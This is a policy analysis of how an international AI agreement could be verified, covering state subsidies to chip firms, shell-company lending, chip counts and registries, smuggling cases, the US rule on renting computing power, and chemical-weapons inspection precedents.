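The OECD's 2019 report *Measuring distortions in international markets* covered 21 large chip firms, including Intel, Samsung, TSMC and SMIC, and found more than $50 billion of government support between 2014 and 2018. Below-market loans and share purchases were particularly large in this industry, and one jurisdiction accounted for most of them. All 21 firms received government help with research or investment, so a government that accuses another of supporting its chip firms may have supported its own.

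A second OECD study, also titled *Measuring distortions in international markets* (2021), widened the sample to 306 manufacturers in 13 sectors from 2005 to 2019. Firms with more than 25 per cent government ownership benefited relatively more from cheap finance.

The OECD's latest update (2026), published in June, uses a database that now covers 525 firms in 15 sectors and 51 countries, according to *China’s rise as No. 2 economic power has created worldwide industrial subsidies* by the Coalition for Prosperous America, an American group that campaigns for protection against imports. The database adds up government grants, tax concessions and below-market borrowing. For borrowing, the economists calculate a firm's average interest rate from its accounts and compare it with a benchmark for a firm with similar credit risk. C's accounts would show $30 million of interest on $1 billion of debt,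 a rate of 3 per cent. With a benchmark of 7 per cent, the gap would be the same $40 million as before.

The total for 2024 was $108 billion, slightly below the 2023 record. It equalled 1.3 per cent of the firms' sales, the highest share since 2009, when sales had collapsed. Since 2005, Chinese firms have received three to eight times as much relative to their sales as firms based in OECD countries. In semiconductors, the worldwide average was just over 2 per cent of sales, while Chinese chip firms received nearly 10 per cent in 2021 and 2022.

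The database's most serious weakness for an AI agreement is that it does not yet include share purchases on soft terms. The OECD says it is working on adding them, and notes that technology firms rely more on shares than on debt and that some governments have supported chip companies in this way. Today's method would count the $40 million in C's loan but not the $40 million in its shares. The 15 sectors covered include chipmakers and telecom equipment makers, but not AI developers or cloud companies.

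Choosing a benchmark interest rate is also difficult. State banks make most corporate loans in China, at rates close to the official one-year lending rate, so there is hardly a private market for comparison. An estimate that used local rates would find little support, and one that used foreign rates could be challenged because the firm does not borrow abroad. Credit ratings can also mislead. If C's rating would imply a rate of 9 per cent on its own merits but implies 7 per cent because the agency expects State A to rescue C, a 7 per cent benchmark misses $20 million a year of state support.

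An average interest rate also doesn't show who lent the money. Suppose C owes $1 billion to B at 3 per cent and another $1 billion to private banks at 7 per cent. The accounts show an average of 5 per cent on $2 billion, and the method still gives the correct figure of $40 million, but it doesn't show that all of it came from B. An investigator can use the figure to decide that C's loans are worth examining, but then has to ask for the loan contracts to identify the source.

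Finally, this method works only if companies publish their accounts, and some have stopped. The OECD could not estimate support for Chinese aerospace firms in 2024 because several large unlisted state companies no longer put their financial statements online. Many Chinese firms that used to list their grants one by one now report a single total under "other income". Several large Russian manufacturers stopped publishing accounts after the invasion of Ukraine. C's founders could do the same, since C has no outside shareholders who would object. An agreement could prevent this by requiring companies with more than a certain amount of computing power to publish what they receive from governments. Italy has required something similar of all subsidised companies since 2017.

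### Loans that go through a company somewhere else

B's money might never appear in C's accounts if B lent it to the shell company D instead. AidData, a research lab at William & Mary in Virginia, has studied this kind of lending by Chinese state banks and companies. The loans often go to a special-purpose company, which exists only to carry out one project. Owners have good reasons to borrow this way, because they can split the risk, and if the project fails, the lender can claim the project's assets but not theirs. Special-purpose companies also publish few audited accounts, and governments often do not have to report the companies' debts.

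AidData's researchers reconstruct a loan by matching loan contracts, borrowers' annual reports and stock exchange filings, bond prospectuses, host governments' debt records and information from the lenders' own websites. They record the country where the borrower is registered separately from the country where the money is used. They also record the borrower's owners, with their nationalities and the size of their stakes. In one case, a group of banks lent Sonangol Sinopec International, a company registered in the Cayman Islands, $1.4 billion for an oil field in Angola. Official statistics would normally count that as lending to the Cayman Islands.

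Tracing state money is slow work. *Chasing China* (Parks, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took 16 full-time and 126 part-time researchers three years and drew on more than 246,000 sources. It identified $2.1 trillion of loans from Chinese state-owned lenders between 2000 and 2023, two to four times as much as earlier estimates. AidData calculates that $354 billion of this went to borrowers registered outside the country where the project was. Special-purpose companies received 17 per cent of Chinese infrastructure lending in 2014 and 51 per cent in 2023. The lenders' overseas branches and subsidiaries made 30 per cent of the loans by 2023, up from 11 per cent in 2000, and some international statistics do not count those loans as Chinese.

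The United States was the largest recipient, with over $200 billion in loans. Many of them first passed through shell companies in the Cayman Islands, Bermuda and Delaware (Tang and Condon, 2025, *China was playing chess while the rest of us were playing checkers*).

Chinese state money paid for Imagination Technologies, a British designer of graphics processors, through a fund and two companies. The fund, Canyon Bridge, was registered in Delaware. It owned a Cayman company, which owned an English company. In November 2017 the fund lent the English company £551.7 million without interest to buy Imagination. The money came from China Reform Holdings, the same state company that now manages the central state companies' fund. Reuters had already traced Canyon Bridge's money to the Chinese government in 2016, using about a dozen filings in China's company register. Even so, Theresa May, then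 prime minister, defended the sale on the grounds that the buyer had an American licence and was subject to American law. The fund later moved to the Cayman Islands.

The benefit formula can also mislead when the lender and the borrower have the same owner, as in the Imagination case. At a market rate of 7 per cent, the interest-free loan looks like support of nearly £39 million a year, but that money stayed with the same owner whether or not the lender charged interest. The better test is whether Canyon Bridge paid more for Imagination than a private buyer would have, or accepted a lower return.

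AidData's totals measure state money, much of which was not support. Parks and colleagues say that profit guided many of the loans to the United States. They also calculate that the average "grant element", the part of a loan that amounts to a gift, fell from 7.4 per cent in 2000 to 1.4 per cent in 2023. That suggests near-commercial terms, but the calculation uses a standard discount rate, not the rate each borrower would otherwise have paid. A risky company may therefore get a great deal of support from a 5 per cent loan with no grant element.

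The method can find a loan only if it leaves a document somewhere, and the average number of official sources for each record fell by 62 per cent between 2010 and 2023. To find D's loan, a researcher would need an entry in B's annual report, a claim that B had registered over D's equipment, or a landlord's filing that mentioned who guaranteed the rent. If none of these were public, the loan would be missing from the database.

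### Making companies report foreign state money

The European Union takes a more direct approach and asks the companies. Its Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which has applied since July 2023, defines a foreign subsidy as a direct or indirect financial contribution from a non-EU state that benefits a company doing business in the EU and is limited to certain firms or industries. The contribution may be a loan, a grant, a share purchase, a guarantee, forgone tax, or a sale or purchase of goods. It may also come from a private body whose conduct is attributable to the state, so the argument about bank P arises here too.

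The reporting duty is wider than the definition. Companies have to report financial contributions in general, and officials at the European Commission decide afterwards which of them were subsidies. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), its first review of the regulation, gives the thresholds:

- For a merger, one of the merging firms, the target or the joint venture has EU sales of at least €500 million, and the parties together received more than €50 million from non-EU states in the previous three years.
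- For a public contract, the estimated value is at least €250 million and the bidder received at least €4 million from a non-EU state in the previous three years. Bidders below €4 million file a short declaration.

A company cannot complete the merger or win the contract until the Commission has finished its review. The Commission can also open a case on its own initiative, as it did before inspecting Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners.

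By the end of May 2026 the Commission had received 273 merger filings, about three times the yearly rate it had expected. It closed 247 after a first look and investigated three in depth. The first was a bid by e&, a telecom operator from the United Arab Emirates, for most of PPF Telecom, which operates in several central and eastern European countries. The Commission found grants, loans and an unlimited state guarantee. It approved the deal in September 2024 after the parties agreed to remove the guarantee and keep e&'s finances apart from PPF's business in the EU. In November 2025 it approved the Abu Dhabi state oil company ADNOC's purchase of Covestro, a German chemicals maker. ADNOC also gave up an unlimited guarantee, and the parties agreed to license some of Covestro's patents to others.

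State guarantees matter because they involve no payment and so leave little for an inspector to find. Suppose State A promised to cover all of C's debts, and a private foreign bank then lent C $1 billion at 4 per cent instead of 7. C would save $30 million a year in interest, though no state bank, fund or shell had paid anything, and the lender could truthfully say that it had acted commercially. In ADNOC's case the guarantee was connected to the company's articles of association, so someone had to read them to find it.

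Public contracts brought in 5,150 submissions. In one case, the state money had gone to a subcontractor. The Portuguese builder Mota-Engil led a bid for a Lisbon metro line, with trains from a subsidiary of the Chinese state company CRRC. The Commission concluded that subsidies to the subcontractor had made the whole bid unduly cheap. It cleared the bid in April 2026, after Mota-Engil replaced CRRC with a Polish supplier. An AI agreement that covered only a developer's own finance would miss similar indirect support, such as cheap computing from a state-funded cloud firm.

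In the other three in-depth contract cases, the bidders withdrew and the Commission closed the file. The Commission counts such withdrawals as deterrence, which is fair for a regulator that wants undistorted tenders, but they are disappointing for verification because the firm keeps its information and goes elsewhere. Compliance is also patchy. The share of large tenders with at least one filing rose from 40 to 70 per cent in the first two years, then dropped to 45 per cent in late 2025.

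Companies complain mostly about the cost of collecting figures on every payment from every foreign government, many of them for ordinary sales. A&O Shearman's *Marking its own homework, or a genuine attempt to reform* calls the burden disproportionate. The Commission's review concluded that the Foreign Subsidies Regulation works and needs no structural change, but the Commission is preparing adjustments for adoption in 2027. These may include higher thresholds and simpler forms, according to White & Case's *The FSR turns three*.

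C could avoid the whole system by renting chips. It would have to file if it bought a European data-centre company with €600 million in sales, but not if D rented 1,500 chips from the same company. An AI agreement should keep the duty to report every state contribution over a fixed sum, but tie it to computing power instead of mergers and bids. Any firm that owns or rents more than a stated number of chips would have to report, so C could no longer avoid reporting by renting. The EU's sanction is hard to copy, however, because the Commission can block a merger or a bid, while a treaty inspector usually has no similar approval to withhold.

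### The chip plants linked to Huawei

All of these methods look for a state behind a private company. In the best-known Chinese chip case, the state was fairly visible, and the customer's identity was in question. In August 2023, Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, that Huawei was building a network of chip plants under other companies' names. Huawei has been on the US Entity List since 2019 and cannot freely buy American chipmaking tools, but an unlisted company could. The association said that Huawei had bought at least two plants, was building at least three more, and was receiving an estimated $30 billion from the central government and Huawei's home city, Shenzhen.

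Other evidence supports part of this. The US government had already put one of the firms, Pengxinwei, on the Entity List in December 2022, and added another, SwaySure, in December 2024. Press reports have described former Huawei staff in senior posts, a Shenzhen city investment company among the owners, and satellite pictures of new plants near one of Huawei's. Huawei has denied links to some of the firms. The $30 billion figure is still an estimate by a trade body that did not publish its calculations and whose members compete with Chinese chipmakers. The pictures prove that the buildings exist, and the share registers can prove that the city paid for them, but neither can establish that Huawei directs the work.

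Investigators could trace who benefits from state money if they could see the sales contracts. Suppose a city fund puts $5 billion into a chip plant and accepts a return of 2 per cent where investors require 10. That is worth $400 million a year in support. If the plant sells its chips at the market price, it keeps the benefit. If it sells them to one customer at cost, much of the benefit goes to that customer, whose accounts would show no loan, grant or state shareholder. An agreement on state support should therefore require every chip plant or data centre with state finance to name its main customers and the prices they pay.

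## Count the chips and the rented computing power

An inspector can count the 1,500 chips in C's unregistered building without knowing who owns them or who paid for them. But someone has to find the chips first, and a company that rents its computing power has no chips of its own to find.

### Ways to check on chips

The count should start with the sellers. A handful of companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, so their invoices cover most of the supply. Outsiders can already estimate much of that supply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it helps Google produce, in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of two million H100s. Epoch also uses customs records to estimate each country's share of the world's chips. An inspector with the invoices could see which customer received which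 chips.

Invoices record only the first buyer. A chip registry would track later changes by requiring each holder to report the serial number whenever it sold, moved or scrapped a chip, much as car owners report a sale. This would take a law and staff but no new technology. The registry would contain only what holders report, so someone would have to check the chips in person.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought governments could immediately begin sending inspectors to declared data centres. The inspectors would count the chips and install security cameras so that no one could remove chips unnoticed. The obstacle is getting permission to enter, especially when a government says the building is private.

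Chips might also report their own location. A server at a known address sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. But the smuggler could extract the key and use it on a computer near the server. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem and think chips probably need better protection against tampering first. Location also doesn't identify the user. A chip that D rents abroad would correctly report its location without revealing that C's engineers were using it.

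Satellite pictures and electricity records can reveal a large undeclared site, but they work less well for small ones. With servers and cooling, 3,600 H100s would draw about 5 megawatts, no more than many factories use. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips instead of searching for secret data centres. They add that the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, and that developers are getting better at training one model across many sites.

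The remaining checks cover what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of hardware that could provide evidence of this. Security features inside a chip could log its work, devices on the network cables could intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors could record physical signs such as power use. In each case, the company declares its computing jobs and a verifier compares the declaration with the evidence, ideally on equipment that keeps the company's models and code secret. For example, the verifier might rerun part of a job to see whether it gives the declared result.

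The verifier must also check that the declared jobs account for all the available chip time. C's 16,000 chips provide 384,000 chip-hours a day. If the jobs the verifier has checked account for only 350,000 of them, the other 34,000 could keep about 1,400 chips busy around the clock, which is as serious a problem for verification as a hidden building.

A cheaper method is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for instance, letting 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. Inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see the company's code.

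| Check | What it can show | Ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier records | How many chips each buyer received | Yes, if suppliers share them |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip, and where | Yes, once a law requires it |
| Counts on site | Whether the declared chips are there | Yes, with access |
| Satellite and power data | That a large site exists | Yes, as supporting evidence |
| Location signals | Roughly where a chip is | Not against a capable state |
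| Limits on connections | That chips can't easily join a large training run | Nearly, with small changes to existing equipment |
| Hardware that reports on workloads | What the chips computed | No, it needs research and testing |

Baker and colleagues think the hardware methods will probably remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. They consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the easiest to start now, though their effectiveness is uncertain. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, concluded that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, but that some would have to wait for new equipment in data centres.

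### The chip balance

Supplier records and counts on site are enough for a chip balance, which compares the chips supplied with the chips lost or retired and the chips found:

missing chips = chips supplied × (1 − expected loss rate) − chips found

Suppose D now buys chips as well as renting them. Suppliers have shipped 16,300 chips to C and 3,700 to D, and inspectors expect 2 per cent of them to have failed. C declares 16,000 chips, and a count confirms the number.

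| | C alone | C and D together |
|---|---|---|
| Chips supplied | 16,300 | 20,000 |
| Expected losses | 326 | 400 |
| Chips that should exist | 15,974 | 19,600 |
| Chips found | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Missing | None | 3,600 |

C has 26 more chips than the inspectors expected, so its own account balances. When they count D's chips as well, 3,600 are missing. C could not plausibly blame breakdowns, because that would mean a fifth of the 20,000 chips had failed. Even a generous 5 per cent loss rate would leave 3,000 missing.

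The result depends on knowing that D belongs to C. An inspector who didn't know this would find that C's records matched the declared sites and report that C had complied. Counting more accurately would not help, because the inspector would not know to include D's chips.

An agreement could make the balance depend less on ownership by requiring every chip that suppliers ship to appear in somebody's declaration. D's 3,700 chips would then be missing from the worldwide total even if nobody had heard of C. Inspectors would know where to start looking, but State A could still reply that a foreign company had lost some chips and that State A was not responsible. Inspectors would then need payments, shared addresses or ownership records to connect D with C. If D's host country had not joined the agreement, D's chips might legitimately appear in no declaration.

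Losses also leave some room for cheating. Suppose inspectors accept any loss rate between 1 and 4 per cent. If C lost 1 per cent of its 16,300 chips but claimed 4, it could hide 489 chips and stay within the accepted range. An agreement could reduce this margin by requiring companies to keep broken chips for inspectors or return them to the manufacturer, which could check the serial numbers.

### How intermediaries have obtained chips

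In the best-known case of an intermediary in chip production, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo ordered chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor from Huawei, which American rules had largely cut off from TSMC since 2020, and found a TSMC chip inside. The chip matched Sophgo's order, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, and the United States put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Lennart Heim, one of Baker's co-authors, estimated that TSMC had made almost three million chips of that design.

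TSMC's records would have shown these chips as sales to Sophgo. A balance might still have raised questions, because a small design firm could hardly have used so many AI chips itself, but Sophgo could have said it had resold them. A laboratory examination of a finished product exposed the arrangement.

The American government responded by requiring new checks from chipmakers and the firms that package chips. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025), these companies must presume that certain advanced chips are export-controlled data-centre chips unless the designer is approved or the companies can show otherwise.

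Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is under suspicion as a buyer of finished chips. In October 2025 the US senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate it. Cotton (2025) described Megaspeed as a spin-off of a cloud company owned by the Chinese government, and wrote that it had received billions of dollars' worth of American chips. Cherney reported for Reuters that Singapore's police were investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of domestic law. US officials had in effect drawn up a chip balance when they noticed, according to Tom's Hardware, that Megaspeed's chip imports did not match the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed.

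Such a mismatch can have two explanations. Megaspeed may have sent chips to China, which would have broken American rules. Or it may have put them in undisclosed data centres and rented them to Chinese customers over the internet. McQue (2026) reports this suspicion in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. American rules did not generally forbid such rentals until November 2026. The balance shows that chips are missing from the disclosed sites, but not which explanation is right.

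In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, Fortune (2026) reported. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the defendants allegedly faked documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits. Tom's Hardware mentions other schemes in which companies removed the chips from servers after an inspection. Inspectors should therefore switch machines on, compare serial numbers and come back unannounced.

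The prosecutors did not name the Southeast Asian company. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who identify it as a Bangkok firm central to Thailand's national AI effort. If they are right, the firm's link to a government programme made it look like a respectable buyer, but this does not mean that Thailand's government knew about the scheme.

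In a separate case the same month, the FBI arrested three people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. They allegedly made false certifications that the servers were not going to China. If each server held the usual eight chips, the order was for 6,000 chips, more than are missing from the balance for C and D.

Some servers go missing as they move between countries. Fortune (2025) reported that servers that might have contained Nvidia chips went from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, and that Singapore's government did not know where they ended up. Three men faced fraud charges. Fortune also reported that the inquiry began with an anonymous tip and that Nvidia had asked the server makers Supermicro and Dell to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had their machines.

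Small orders are even harder to notice. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. They bought the chips from companies without the proper credentials, as part of much larger contracts. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These quantities are too small to train a leading model, but the same routes could carry more.

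Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit that converts other chips into H100s by computing power, were smuggled to China by the end of 2025. The median is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total. The low end has the firmest support, since indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000. The rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. The think tank CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips, but this is hard to compare with Epoch AI's figure because it covers only 2024 and counts chips of all kinds.

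Trade statistics give some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap deserves an explanation, but it does not prove smuggling by itself, because customs offices can legitimately disagree about what counts as a server or which country goods came from.

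The uncertainty matters for any new agreement because inspectors need an opening figure to check later counts against. Epoch's low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 360 clusters of 3,600 chips. If China signed an agreement tomorrow, nobody outside the country could tell whether its declaration of existing chips was complete. Inspectors could track new chips fairly well from the factory onwards, but for several years they would have only an estimate of the existing stock.

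### The American rule on rented computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could often rent one abroad. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that its rules did not cover computing capacity supplied over a network. BIS confirmed that view in 2014.

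A new rule has largely closed the gap since 19 November. As BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs the licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get one by 17 February 2027 or risk losing access to future exports.

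BIS measures "significant" in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The rule applies above 12,000,000 TPP, which is about 758 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

Newer chips are faster, so fewer of them reach the threshold. About 333 of Nvidia's B200s would be enough.

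Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chipmakers must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for the systems that recommend products and posts. The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

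If State A were on the American list, the landlord would need a licence to rent D its 1,500 H100s. The chips have a combined TPP of about 23.7 million, nearly twice the threshold, and D's ultimate parent, C, has its headquarters in State A. The licence would be required whether or not C is private. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a landlord cannot ignore warning signs. But if D produces convincing papers naming somebody else as its owner, the landlord might rent to it in good faith.

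D could also divide its order. Two landlords who each supplied 750 H100s would be just under the threshold, at 11.9 million TPP each. BIS partly addresses this by counting "linked" data centres together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links. One company with two connected sites would probably fall under the rule. The rule's effect is less clear if C's engineers use their own software to connect chips from two landlords who don't know of each other. The sites might be linked in practice, but neither landlord would know it.

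Industry has until 19 January 2027 to comment, so its objections are not yet final. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how sites are added up. An operator with a dozen connected data centres could exceed the threshold by serving modest numbers of Chinese customers at each. The firm suggests such operators consider separating the chips that serve these customers. It also considers some of BIS's statements about earlier rentals significant but open to challenge. A company that relied on the 2009 opinion would understandably object if officials now treated its past business as illegal.

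In April 2025 SIA (2025), the association of American chipmakers, objected that an earlier rule, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, covered mainstream products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. That rule set up a worldwide licensing system, which the government never enforced and has now formally withdrawn. The new rule meets some of SIA's criticism, since it has a size threshold for rentals and exempts recommendation systems. Checking who owns each customer will still be costly, and most of the cost will fall on companies that rent computing power to legitimate customers.

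In return for that cost, an AI agreement would gain useful evidence, because companies that rent out computing power know things about their customers that satellites can't detect. Negotiators could require these companies to identify any customer, of any nationality, that rents more than a stated amount, and to report to a joint body instead of one government. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote access rule. That rule could become a bargaining chip in trade talks, as the Affiliates Rule did.

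### How small a hidden cluster can be

A limit of 758 H100s makes sense only if smaller clusters are fairly harmless. The US rule limits speed, but a training run depends on speed and time, so a patient customer can do a great deal below the limit. The estimates in the 2025 draft treaty assumed chips running near their full rated speed. Real training runs often reach less than half of it. At 40 per cent, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, which gives these times:

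| Size of training run | 758 H100s | 3,600 H100s | 16,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 38 days | 8 days | 2 days |
| 10^25 operations | About a year | 80 days | 18 days |
| 10^26 operations | Over 10 years | 2.2 years | 6 months |

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. D's missing chips would have been a minor concern if a leading model needed well over 10^26 operations, as many people had assumed.

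A training run "under 10^26" operations could be just under that figure or far under it, which changes how long it would take. The 3,600 missing H100s would need about eight months for a run of 3 × 10^25 operations, and the same number of B200s would need about three and a half. A run of 9 × 10^25 would take the H100s two years, by which time the model might be out of date. So a few thousand chips could probably train a strong model, but probably not the best one of its year.

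The computing needed for a given result also falls as methods improve, and Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. If that amount fell threefold each year, a model that took 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. The missing chips could then train it in about three months. An agreement should therefore let a technical body lower the thresholds regularly without a new treaty each time.

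Training time alone understates what C could do with D's chips. Developers also need computing power for experiments, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company with only a hidden cluster would have to run its experiments there too, but C can run them openly on its 16,000 declared chips and use D only for the forbidden training run. The same hidden cluster is therefore more useful to a large declared developer than to a newcomer, so inspectors should look hardest for affiliates of companies that already train models.

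Some dangerous uses need far fewer chips. A company that already has a finished model can adapt it for a military customer, or remove its safeguards, with a small fraction of the original computing power. If a model fits on a server with eight chips, 758 chips can run more than 90 copies at once. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to cases where thousands of chips run for several months, so most of the verification methods they describe would miss these smaller uses. Checking a promise about how people use finished models requires evidence from staff and customers as well as a chip count.

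For training, State A's register of sites with over 1,000 chips has about the right threshold, but it counts each site separately. C could connect four buildings with 900 chips each and have 3,600 chips without having to register any of the buildings. Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to use such distributed training once an agreement bans large runs, and think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. The register should add up the chips at all the sites that a company and its affiliates own or rent, whether or not a cable connects them, because inspectors can count sites more easily than they can prove that the sites work together.

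The chip balance must also be accurate enough to reveal a cluster of that size. In a country with 360,000 advanced chips, an error of one percentage point in the loss rate could hide 3,600 chips. A single national total would therefore miss D's chips even if every supplier reported honestly. Inspectors would have to calculate a separate balance for each company and match serial numbers, so that D's 3,700 chips appeared as one large gap instead of being mistaken for ordinary breakdowns across the country.

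## Get inspectors into sites that are said to be private

Suppose the chip balance shows that C and D are missing 3,600 chips, and a satellite picture shows a new building with large cooling units on C's land. Inspectors need to go inside, but C's founders say the building is private property, and State A's foreign ministry says it has no power to let the inspectors in.

Arms-control bodies have long inspected privately owned sites, because private firms make most of the world's chemicals and run many of its nuclear plants. Usually, a treaty binds the state to allow inspections, and the state then passes a law that obliges companies to admit the inspectors.

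### From the treaty to the factory gate

Britain, for example, passed the Chemical Weapons Act in 1996 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects the convention's members. Companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals must give the government information and let OPCW inspectors in, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). A company that refuses breaks British law, whoever owns it. Officials deal with about 350 organisations a year.

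Each step can fail. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined the treaty, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. A state can also join and never pass the law. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) reports that, of the 24 states in a UN conference on weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, 14 had comprehensive laws, five had partial ones and five had none, including two that had not joined the convention. A member state without such a law may be telling the truth when it says it cannot open a factory to inspectors, but it has broken the treaty by not passing one.

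The American law of 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention provides no such veto. If an owner turns inspectors away, American officials need a judge's warrant, and the Senate insisted on stricter grounds for warrants for surprise inspections than for routine ones.

The last step depends on officials knowing the company exists. Britain's officials can write to 350 organisations because they have a list of them, and a new shell company with a rented warehouse would not be on it.

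### A chemical inspection, step by step

The process starts with a declaration. The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, or schedules, ranging from nerve agents with almost no peaceful use to chemicals that industry makes in bulk. It also covers ordinary plants that make organic chemicals and might switch to making more dangerous ones. A state must declare such a plant, whoever owns it, if it made more than 200 tonnes in the previous year, or more than 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

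Declarations for the previous year are due by 31 March. By the 2026 deadline, 66 states with something to declare had filed, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). For the year before, 69 such states filed on time and 21 filed late, including Kuwait, which was about a year late.

The OPCW's staff then choose which plants to visit. For ordinary plants the choice is partly random, with some weight for geography and what the staff know about each site. The convention limits inspections of a country's ordinary and Schedule 3 plants to three a year plus 5 per cent of the number declared, with a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such plants therefore receives at most eight inspections a year.

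An ordinary plant gets five days' notice, and the visit lasts no more than 24 hours. A plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals gets 48 hours' notice, and inspectors may stay for up to four days. They tour the site, compare equipment and records with the declaration, and sometimes take samples.

Companies protect their secrets through "managed access", where the inspected side limits what inspectors see but still lets them answer their question. Staff may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may also insist that a chemical analysis reveal only whether a listed chemical is present, so that inspectors don't learn, for example, the recipe for a new paint.

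OPCW inspectors give the inspected state their preliminary findings within a day of finishing. The full report goes to the OPCW's Director-General within 30 days of the visit, after the state has had a chance to comment on it.

By the end of August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries. It used to plan 241 a year, cut this to 200 in 2024 and 2025, and will return to 241 in 2027. The UK welcomed the return to 241 in its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*. Countries have declared several thousand plants, so most wait years for a visit.

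In Britain, organisations with ordinary plants filed 352 yearly declarations from 2021 to 2025, and inspectors made 16 visits to them. That is a chance of about 4.5 per cent a year, or one visit every 22 years on average. The pandemic reduced the number of visits, but even in 2024, the busiest of those years, the chance was only 9 per cent. A firm that needed a single year for something forbidden would probably finish without being inspected, and an undeclared plant could not be selected for a visit at all.

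### The inspection that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections to look for undeclared plants. Any member can demand one at any place in another member's territory, private or public, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request.

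The accused state learns of the inspection at least 12 hours before the team lands. It must soon start recording the vehicles that leave the site, but it can dispute the boundary and what inspectors may see. The team may wait up to 108 hours after landing to get inside.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. An accuser would have to name a place, which might reveal a spy or a satellite's abilities. If a guilty state cleaned up the site before inspectors arrived, it would look innocent. The accused could also retaliate by demanding to inspect the accuser's own plants. Governments have had less confrontational options, such as asking questions privately or requesting technical help.

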